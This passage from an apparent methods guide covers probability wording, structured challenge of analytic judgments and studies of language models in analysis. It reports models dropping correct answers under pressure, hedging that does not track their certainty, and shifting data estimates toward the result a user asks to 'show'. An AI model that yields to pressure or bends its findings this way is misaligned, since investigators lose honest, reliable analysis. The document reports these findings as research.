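ODNI doesn't allow analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Leaving out the likelihood is no better. Friedman and colleagues describe this problem in the US agencies' 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The report printed a list of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell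 whether the National Security Agency thought this was less probable or considered the evidence weaker. Anthropic likewise expressed "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind GTG-1002 without saying how probable it was.

### Phrases that leave the probability out

Evidence is "consistent with" a hypothesis if the hypothesis doesn't rule it out, so evidence described this way can be very weak. Speaking Russian is consistent with working for Russian intelligence, but many millions of Russian speakers don't work for it. A person "linked to" a government could be its employee, a contractor, or a stranger who rented the same server, and the phrase doesn't specify which. "Suspected" leaves out who suspects something and how strongly, so one writer may use it for a likelihood of 20 percent and another for 90 percent.

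"We assess" is almost as vague. Friedman and colleagues note that it implies little more than that the statement is likely true. The mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq used this phrase in claiming that Baghdad had resumed making chemical weapons.

An invented attribution shows how much a sentence can omit:

> The activity is consistent with a suspected state-linked actor from Country A.

A fuller version might read:

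> There is about a 60 percent chance ("likely" on the ODNI scale) that the operator is a contractor in Country A working for its government. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests mainly on briefings that the operator addressed to a ministry, and we could not verify that the ministry ordered or received them. The main alternative, at about 30 percent, is a private firm in Country A that hoped to sell the briefings. The remaining 10 percent covers everyone else, including an impostor abroad. We would raise the 60 percent if we found evidence of a payment from the ministry, and lower it if we found evidence that the operator offered the same briefings to private buyers.

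The last two sentences follow ODNI's advice to name indicators that would change a judgment. They also tell other investigators what to look for.

The fuller version separates where the operator is from who they work for. Its numbers imply a 90 percent chance that the operator is in Country A, but only a 60 percent chance that the operator is a government contractor. The phrase "very likely linked to Country A" would be accurate about the location, but many readers would take it as a statement about the government.

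### What readers make of the words

A scale only helps if readers use it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether they do with 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer meant. One group saw only the words. The others could open the ODNI scale through a link, see the range by hovering over the word, or read the range in brackets after it.

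The researchers divided the overlap between each person's range and the official one by the total span the two ranges cover. This measure is strict, since someone who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 75 percent scores only 60 percent, even though that range lies entirely within ODNI's 55 to 80. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalyzed the data by measuring the share of each person's range that fell inside the official one. The same person scores 100 percent on that measure.

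| What readers saw | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official range, Wintle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on moving the cursor | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

On either measure, the brackets helped much more than the link. Only 47 percent of the people who had the link opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Budescu and colleagues on climate reports, in which readers clicked on the scale only one time in eight. A scale printed at the back of a threat report will probably not help most readers much.

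Brackets can cause a different misunderstanding. Mandel and Irwin point out that a reader who sees "likely [55–80%]" may think the analyst estimated that range for this particular event, when it only defines the word. The analyst's own range might be 75 to 85 percent, which straddles two of ODNI's terms. Giving the analyst's own number or range avoids this problem.

A report may be able to state likelihood in numbers alone. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested NATO's scale on 1,202 people. Readers' interpretations matched the scale better when they saw numbers, with or without the words, than when they saw words alone.

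If a report gives a likelihood as both a word and a number, it should put the number first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research showing that people tend to associate "unlikely" with things that never happen. In one experiment, "unlikely [20% chance]" still led people toward outcomes at the extreme end of the range or beyond it, while "20% chance [unlikely]" produced answers spread fairly evenly around the correct one.

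The probability people attach to a word also depends on what it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Readers of misuse reports might likewise take "possible weapons research" to be more probable than "possible spam". Readers' opinions may also affect how they interpret these words. In Budescu and colleagues' climate studies, interpretations varied with people's ideology and beliefs about climate change, but Wintle and colleagues found no relationship between political orientation and people's best estimates for the intelligence statements.

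Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers do the reverse. In an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was described as "quite uncertain", even though other people had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. An investigator who writes that there is "some possibility" that a user is planning an attack may therefore nudge a colleague toward calling the police without intending to.

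### The case for and against numbers

PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments are not based on quantitative data, and readers might take a figure like 55 percent as more precise than it is. In a leading intelligence textbook quoted by Friedman and colleagues, Mark Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Numbers could even make judgments worse if analysts tend to be overconfident, because an extreme number might do more damage than a vague word.

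Friedman and colleagues tested this objection with 888,328 forecasts from the IARPA tournaments, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world events. They replaced the forecasters' numbers with coarser ones that matched the categories analysts use: two for phrases like "we assess", three for confidence levels and seven for a scale like ODNI's. The coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate, which would not have happened if the extra precision had been false. The result did not depend on extreme forecasts, short time horizons or a particular scoring method. It also held for a broad range of forecasters, not just the highly educated or numerate.

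To see how rounding can lose accuracy, suppose a forecaster gives one kind of event a 57 percent chance and another a 78 percent chance, and each happens exactly that often. Both are "likely" on ODNI's scale. If a reader replaces both numbers with the middle of that range, 67.5 percent, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.245 to 0.256 for the first kind and from 0.172 to 0.183 for the second. But if both kinds of event happened 67.5 percent of the time, the same replacement would improve the forecasts. The results therefore suggest that the forecasters' finer distinctions contained real information.

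This evidence applies better to some questions in a misuse case than to others. IARPA chose questions whose outcomes judges could eventually record. Whether a banned group will return within a month is a similar question, and investigators can learn from their mistakes on it. Who paid the group may never become known, so there is less reason to think an investigator can tell a 60 percent chance of state sponsorship from a 65 percent one. Rounding is a reasonable compromise. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat multiples of five as approximate but read a number like 52 as precise. They also warn that readers with poor numeracy can misinterpret numbers.

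Agencies that tried numbers had mixed results. The Defense Intelligence Agency began adding percentages to two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a CIA article. It later discontinued the trial, according to the National Intelligence University. In Canada, the intelligence manager Alan Barnes had a unit add numbers to its likelihood terms from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues recount that staff resisted at first, partly because percentages might look scientifically calculated, but got used to the numbers. Barnes also reported that people paid more attention to the judgments, but he was describing his own project and had no comparison group.

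In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used ODNI's framework, and proposes a simpler scale with four broader categories. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that merging categories would lose information, though information is also lost when analysts ignore the scale. Writing "about 60 percent" takes no more effort than choosing between four words.

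Writers may also have reasons to be vague. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) ran two experiments in which people had to communicate numerical estimates, and found that they used words strategically when they wanted to persuade. An AI company that has announced a major state-backed campaign may want readers to believe the announcement. If its investigators thought the probability was 80 percent, the company can write "highly likely" and let readers imagine 95 percent without saying anything false.

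People also seem to repeat numbers more accurately than words. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied messages from official documents on subjects such as politics and public health, and concluded that numbers were more likely than words to convey them accurately and without bias. This was a conference poster, so the evidence is fairly thin. The finding still matters for threat reports, because most people learn of an attribution from a news article about the report.

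### How language models read the words

Language models now read and write many of these sentences. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability, from 0 to 100, each of 11 expressions describes. The expressions ranged from "impossible" to "certain". They repeated each question ten times and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

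On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other expressions higher numbers than people did. "Possible" had the largest gap, about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average is a poor guide to how any one reader will understand the word, because some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others close to an even chance. Neither ODNI nor PHIA has plain "possible" on its scale, and a model that drafts a report should avoid it too.

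Because of the upward shift, if a model writes that an attack is "unlikely", a human reader will tend to infer a lower probability than the model assigns to the word. If a person writes "unlikely" and a model converts it to a number, the number will tend to be higher than the person meant. The gap was about 2 points larger for negative words like "unlikely" than for positive ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

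Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, so a team that uses a small model to sort reports by likelihood should test it first.

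Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but did not remove the upward shift. It also produced confused answers from some models. One small model explained how rarely the question's text would occur in ordinary writing, and so gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 percent. The study did not test whether showing the models a scale like ODNI's would correct the shift, and it used only one wording for each type of question.

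This experiment tested the words on their own, but in a report they are part of a claim that the model may already treat as true or false. Petridis and colleagues describe an earlier study by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. People did this too, but much less. If a model's training data included many news stories blaming a certain government for an attack, the model may overestimate the probability an analyst meant by "it is unlikely that the government was involved". A team can check for this by giving the model the same sentence with different governments named in it and comparing its estimates.

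### Whether a model's hedges mean anything

When an analyst writes "likely", a reader can at least assume the analyst feels more sure than not. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, tested whether the wording of three small open models also reflects how certain they are. They asked each model the same factual question several times. If a model's answers contradict one another, it is uncertain, and its wording should show this. They scored the match between wording and consistency from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated.

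The models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt, and at most 0.60 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. For example, one model named the director of a film without hedging, although it gave other names when asked again. The researchers then trained the models on their own answers, with hedges added to match how often the answers agreed. This raised the scores to as high as 0.79 and reduced accuracy only slightly.

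Such training matches a model's wording to the consistency of its answers, not to their accuracy. A model that names the same wrong hacking group every time would learn to call its answer "certain". Ulmer and colleagues compared wording with accuracy and found that five commercial models hedged very inconsistently, with calibration errors as high as 44 percent. Some used firmer language when they were right, and others when they were wrong.

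These studies used general questions rather than misuse cases, and newer models may hedge better. For now, an investigator should not assume that "likely" in a model's draft reflects any weighing of the evidence. It is safer for a person to supply each probability and for the model to copy it. A simple search can then find any probability words the model added.

### When the judgment itself is wrong

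Fixed terms keep readers from misunderstanding a judgment, but the judgment can still be wrong. In the earlier invented case, adding the reseller hypothesis cut the chance of a stolen key from 56 percent ("likely" on ODNI's scale) to 31 percent ("unlikely"). If the investigators had published the first figure with a careful statement of confidence, readers would have understood it and still been misled. Stating the number makes the mistake easier to find, because colleagues can ask what makes up the other 44 percent, and the team can later check how often such judgments prove true.

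## Does having someone attack a judgment improve it?

A team can also assign someone to look for weaknesses in a report's conclusion before the report goes out. Intelligence analysts call this red-teaming a judgment, which is different from attacking a computer system to test it. Criticism seems to improve some decisions, but many experiments measured only people's confidence or the number of ideas they had. Language models now make criticism quick and easy to get, though a model will probably miss many of the errors in a draft it wrote itself.

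### Five ways to challenge one claim

Suppose a company has linked 40 accounts, and its investigators think there is an 80 percent chance that the government of Country A runs them. They could challenge this conclusion in at least five ways.

| Method | What people do | Error it should catch | What it might find here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | List what must be true for the conclusion to hold, and ask what supports each item | A premise that nobody tested | The accounts may not have a single operator, because a reseller could explain the link |
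| Devil's advocacy | One person argues against the conclusion | Agreement that came too early | A private firm might run the accounts to win government contracts |
| Rival teams | Two teams build separate cases from the same evidence | An outlook that a whole team shares | Fraud specialists see a scam where espionage specialists saw spying |
| Premortem | Everyone assumes the conclusion proved wrong and writes down why | Overconfidence, and doubts people keep to themselves | The working hours fit a neighboring country too |
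| Independent review | An outsider examines the original evidence and reaches a conclusion before seeing the team's | Mistakes in handling the evidence | The "ministry document" is a template that anyone can download |

Each method can miss errors that another would catch. A devil's advocate who works from the team's summary can't tell that it gives the wrong date for a login. An independent reviewer with the original logs can catch that error, but may share the team's assumption that anyone who writes briefings for a ministry works for it.

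### Assigned and sincere dissent

Devil's advocacy has some support from experiments. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier studies found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people without one, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, describes the usual comparison as an "expert-based" approach without conflict, so some of the benefit may come from having any reason to look at the advice again.

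The same line of research includes dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared this method with devil's advocacy in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer to finish their plans but produced better assumptions, as rated for quality rather than accuracy.

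An assigned critic may be less useful than someone who really disagrees. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes how the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this. Participants discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had scripted. One of these people always made the same arguments for a much higher payment, but did so either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

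Participants who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their own view, whereas those who heard the sincere dissenter considered other views. In a follow-up experiment in 2001, sincere dissent also led to more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocacy. Neither experiment tested whether people reached a correct answer. De Dreu and Weingart cite research from 2002 in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion.

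These results are consistent with Schwenk's, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than someone who really doubts the judgment. If an investigator thinks the 40 accounts belong to a private firm, the team should ask that person to argue for that view.

### Imagining that the judgment was wrong

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, recommended the premortem as a way to make people feel safe voicing doubts. The leader announces that the project has failed, everyone writes down possible reasons alone, and the group then hears them in turn. Klein wrote that imagining an event had already happened improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" by 30 percent. But Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the 1989 study behind this claim counted reasons without assessing their quality.

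Collins describes two later tests. In one, from 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Reducing confidence helps only if people were overconfident to begin with.

The second test, by Gallop and Bischoff in 2016, comes closer to measuring accuracy. Teams drawn from 101 experienced program managers and engineers had 45 minutes to identify what could go wrong with adding a new fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the judges could compare the teams' lists with serious problems that the original planners had missed. Premortem teams were better at identifying these problems than brainstorming teams, and they listed more risks that the judges considered both creative and plausible. However, the test was about finding risks in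 a plan, which is a different task from working out who runs an account.

A premortem can also give people an excuse. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, in which people imagined failing at tasks such as predicting basketball results or reaching a health goal. The premortem lowered their confidence, but they blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck. They were also no more likely than others to respond by, for example, doing research or changing a prediction. An investigator who imagines that an attribution was wrong might likewise blame an unusually skilled impostor without considering that they had failed to read a log.

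People can do a simpler version alone by considering the opposite. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong opinions on the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. Telling students to be unbiased had little effect. The bias largely disappeared when students were asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. The experiment measured how fairly people treated evidence, not whether their conclusions were right.

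Two other experiments did compare people's answers with the truth. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that writing down reasons against an answer improved calibration on general-knowledge questions. In 2009 Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig had people estimate the dates of historical events, then assume the first estimate was wrong and make another. The average of the two was more accurate than the first estimate, but averaging the first estimate with another person's helped more.

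An investigator can copy this procedure. If the first estimate for Country A is 80 percent and the second is 50, the average is 65 percent. The average is closer to the truth than the first estimate only if the first estimate was too high.

### Team B

A challenge can also replace a mistaken judgment with a worse one. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders challenge the official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, using the same secret data as the agency's analysts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, now usually called Team B, which covered Soviet objectives.

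Team B reasonably argued that the CIA counted weapons carefully but tended to assume that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But Team B's own conclusions went wrong in the opposite direction. As the arms control scholar Anne Hessing Cahn recounted in 1993, the panel expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as it turned out to have. The panel also found no sign that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the navy might already have deployed one.

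The choice of panel members made such errors more likely. Most already believed that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and the Senate intelligence committee later criticized the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. Sincere dissent was not enough to prevent these errors, because the dissenters agreed with one another and nobody attacked their case as they had attacked the CIA's.

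The same could happen if a company asked specialists in Country A's spying to review the 40 accounts. They might treat the lack of payments from the government as proof that it hides them well. The company should hold the challengers to the same standards as the original investigators, including stating a probability and listing the evidence that would change their minds.

### A language model as devil's advocate

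A model can criticize every draft without putting a career at risk, and some experiments suggest that this kind of help improves decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each member had some facts the others lacked, and each member's information favored a different candidate, so the groups had to pool what they knew. Investigators are in a similar position when one has read the logs and another has the payment records.

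In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. It could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It was not told which candidate was right. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 percent of these groups, compared with 32.6 percent of the groups without a model.

This is a real gain in accuracy, but nobody can tell how much of it came from the devil's advocacy, since nearly everyone with the model also saw its summaries. The experiment also counted a group with two correct votes and one wrong vote as a failure. Groups with the model agreed more often, so part of the gain may have come from the model helping members settle on one answer. A human facilitator might have done as well as the model.

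A model could also support a junior investigator who doubts an attribution that senior colleagues favor. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Counterarguments from a model improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. When the model also posted the junior's private objections as if they were its own, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study did not assess whether the groups' decisions were right. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), juniors described a model's effect on the outcome as subtle, and one questioned whether it was worth the effort.

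### Models that give way when pressed

A team might have one model write a draft, a second criticize it and the first revise it. The revision could be worse than the draft, because models often abandon correct answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to seven models with their reasoning modes off. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option, which they had instructed a model to write.

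The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, gave up 17.5 percent of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4 percent, and the small Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97.3 percent. When the researchers told each model that it had written the argument in an earlier session, the average rate rose by 7 percentage points. A team that uses one model as both drafter and critic should therefore not tell the drafter who wrote the criticism.

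Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, found that whether a model gives in to pressure depends most on whether it can check the claim. They pressed eight newer models over three turns to accept a wrong answer. With reasoning off, the models had accepted it by the last turn in 1.3 percent of conversations about simple facts, but in 29.7 percent of those about logic puzzles that required combining many clues. Most concessions on these puzzles came from models that couldn't reliably solve them. Plain repetition worked slightly better than fallacies or emotional appeals.

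When Yang and colleagues set two of the models to maximum reasoning, both stopped conceding on these puzzles. More reasoning may help less with attribution, which also requires combining clues but rarely has fixed rules that exclude every wrong answer. If the evidence can't settle who runs the 40 accounts, the drafter may follow whichever argument came last.

Vague criticism seems especially unhelpful. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without new content made models drop correct answers but did not make them fix wrong ones. A critic should therefore point to a log entry that the draft misreads or an explanation that it omits. A person can then check the objection before anyone changes the conclusion.

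### Debate between models

Some systems have several models exchange arguments until they agree. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from seven providers whether 600 pieces of code were correct. The models first answered alone, then saw one another's verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. Shu followed the 291 pieces on which every model gave a readable answer in every round. These were easier than average, because the models gave unreadable answers more often when they disagreed. The share of unanimous verdicts on these pieces rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent after one round of debate, but accuracy changed by less than one point.

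About 80 percent of the increase in unanimity also appeared when Shu asked the models to reconsider without seeing any other answers, so persuasion was not the main cause. In the first round, a close vote was a useful warning that the majority might be wrong. Across all 600 pieces, the majority was right 65.3 percent of the time when the vote was four to three and 85.5 percent of the time otherwise. Debate removed this warning, because by the third round every wrong verdict among the 291 pieces was unanimous.

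Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had three small models debate copies of themselves. Debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, compared with copies that reconsidered alone. The researchers also interrupted models that were about to change their answers, before the models had written any reasoning. For one model, 65 percent of the changes after debate had already happened by then, compared with 22 percent of the changes after reconsidering alone. A model may therefore decide to accept a criticism before it writes its explanation for doing so.

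Debate looks better when different models estimate numbers or probabilities. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 202 events, read one another's forecasts and then forecast again. Their combined error, measured by a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, fell by about 4 percent when all three had the same information. It fell by a similar amount when each had different information, but that result could be due to chance. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

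Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found the same contrast between different models and copies of the same model. The models estimated how many disks were in a jar and judged whether a conference had accepted a paper. After discussion, groups of different models gave answers closer to the right one than the average of their first answers. Their forecasts of 2026 World Cup matches also improved.

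Using different models can't be the whole explanation, since Shu's seven models also differed and gained almost nothing. One possible reason is that a model can adjust a probability slightly in response to a good argument, but can only keep or flip a yes-or-no verdict. Investigators who try debate should ask for probabilities and keep the first answers, which show where the models disagreed.

### What a second opinion is worth

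Like the second reviewer of an alert, a critic helps only if it is right where the drafter is wrong. Suppose each of them judges whether an attribution is correct, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of cases. If their errors are correlated, the formula is:

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the error rate and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always go wrong together.

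| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of the drafter's errors the critic catches | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% | 11% |
| 0.56 | 13% | 35% | 15% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If the drafter and the critic make errors independently, their agreement reduces the chance of a mistake from 20 to 6 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, agreement reduces it only to 15 percent, and the critic misses about two thirds of the drafter's errors.

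The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The paper calculates how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × r. With r = 0.56, the three models were equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.12 = 1.4 independent judges. On average, each model was right about 92 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 93 percent of the time, so the extra opinions added little.

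Using a critic from another company is therefore not enough. In the same tests, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

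*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. This figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives even independent forecasters errors in the same direction.

A weaker model may make more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. But the small models were wrong much more often, and a panel of both kinds did slightly worse by majority vote than the three leading models alone. None of these studies covered attribution, where investigators often never learn the right answer and so can't measure the correlation directly.

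A critic that shares the drafter's model, prompt and evidence is likely to be close to the bottom row of the table. If the model doesn't know that a certain hosting company rents servers to anyone, it will overlook this in both roles. A prompt that calls the 40 accounts "the Country A cluster" may steer both answers the same way. If both work from a summary that omits the reseller's payment records, neither can find them. Running the model twice adds some random variation but doesn't supply the missing records.

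A different model can't supply them either, so the critic also needs different evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites research in which giving each model its own share of the evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions. Shu ran the code on a fifth of its test cases and let the result replace one model's vote. Before the debate, this corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, all where the vote was split four to three. After the debate, it changed nothing because the votes were no longer close. An investigator should therefore contact the reseller before anyone reads the model's draft.

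## Can language models weigh hypotheses reliably?

When a reseller or a victim supplies new evidence, a team may ask a language model which explanation the evidence favors. Models have become good at finding the traces of an attack in a log, but there is less reason to trust their choice between explanations, which can depend on how the investigator words the request.

### Structured techniques for models

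Most experiments on ACH gave people a list of hypotheses, so the results could hardly show whether structured techniques help anyone think of better ones. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 language models in *Before the Action*. Their benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases, 625 from science and 363 from investigations of company finances, computer failures and accidents.

To build the cases, the researchers had GPT-5.4 remove the conclusions from finished documents, such as official accident reports, while keeping facts like the timeline and the maintenance history. The models being tested then proposed explanations worth investigating and gave evidence for them. They were asked for one hypothesis in the science cases and could give several in the others.

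Such a task has no single correct answer, so the researchers compared answers in pairs. A judge model read the case and two models' answers, then chose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". These counted as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 wins for A. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results to offset any preference for the answer shown first.

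They turned the results into ratings with the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which gives each competitor a strength, s:

P(A beats B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B) + θ × √(s(A) × s(B))]

Here θ reflects how common ties are. If A has a strength of 3, B has a strength of 1 and θ is 0.5, A wins about 62 percent of comparisons, loses 21 percent and ties the rest. The published ratings put these strengths on a scale that starts every model at 1,500. With no techniques, the models' final ratings ranged from 1,308 to 1,645.

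In a second mode, the models could choose from 12 techniques adapted from intelligence analysis, including ACH, devil's advocacy and the premortem, and apply several in sequence. The effect ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6. It was almost uncorrelated with a model's baseline performance, with a correlation of -0.10.

The kind of case seems to have mattered more. With the techniques, 11 of the 15 models got higher ratings on the investigative cases, but 12 got lower ratings on the science cases. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 100 points on the science cases and about 15 on the investigative ones. Perhaps the techniques mainly produce more explanations, which helps only when a model can submit more than one. The investigative results are mildly encouraging for misuse cases, which resemble accident investigations more than research proposals.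 But the gains may come from the extra steps rather than the techniques themselves.

Zhong and colleagues read some of the models' intermediate work and found a problem they call candidate compression. A model would list several plausible explanations while applying the techniques, then leave most of them out of its final answer. In a misuse case, it might list a reseller as a possible explanation while brainstorming but omit it from the answer the investigator reads. The researchers consider this only a possible cause of the losses, but an investigator can easily guard against it by asking for every explanation the model generated at any step.

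A high rating does not mean that a hypothesis was true, because the judge looked at qualities such as how well the hypotheses fit the facts, how different they were from one another and how useful they would be to an investigator. The researchers also entered hypotheses derived from the original documents as an anonymous competitor, and three models beat it. But these hypotheses were not a record of what had happened, since GPT-5.4 was instructed to write the ones for accidents from a different angle than the official cause.

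The judge model's overall ranking closely matched that of human experts. But when the researchers repeated the comparisons with a second judge model, the two models gave the same verdict in only about two thirds of them. The disagreements largely averaged out over hundreds of cases, which can't happen when an investigator asks a model to assess a single case.

### When the prompt contains the conclusion

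Researchers need cases with known answers to check whether a model's conclusions are true. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) created one by simulating five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged. They programmed prices at the merged hospitals to rise by about 8 percent in cardiology, 10 percent in maternity and 7 percent in the emergency room, but not in three other departments.

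The true average increase across all six departments was therefore 4.17 percent by the end of the period. The increases built up slowly, so a competent analysis that averaged over all the months after the merger would give a lower figure, 1.8 or 2.2 percent depending on the method.

Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 models, which could write and run their own code. They used three prompts, in which the user wanted to "determine" whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to "show" that they do, or to "show" that they do not. Most models answered each prompt 30 times, and the Gemini models 15 times. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the same data relabeled as shop revenue, for a total of 2,160 answers.

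They measured accuracy under the neutral prompt and then calculated how much of a model's estimate disappeared when the user wanted to show no increase:

share lost = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate

For example, a model that estimates 2 percent under the neutral prompt and 0.5 percent under pressure has lost 75 percent of its estimate.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt were often the ones whose estimates shifted most toward the result a prompt requested. Asking the models to show no increase strongly reduced the estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Asking for an increase generally raised the estimates from the best models. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable. The relabeled data produced the same overall pattern.

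The wording affected the models' methods too. Few answers allowed for the slow build-up of the price increases, and those that did came disproportionately from leading models that had been told to show an increase. Allowing for the build-up was correct here, but it tends to make the estimate larger. A reviewer who checked only whether the method was defensible would not notice that the models had used it mainly when the user wanted a large effect.

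The measure may exaggerate the conflict between accuracy and stability because it expresses each change as a proportion of the original estimate. A poor model whose estimate falls from 20 to 15 percent loses a quarter of it, while a good model whose estimate falls from 2 to 0.5 percent loses three quarters, despite moving fewer percentage points. One could also object that a user who wants to "show" something is asking for a persuasive case. Allen and Peterson reply that a model can present its findings sympathetically without changing the estimate. This seems right for investigators, who need to know how strong the evidence is before they decide how to present it.

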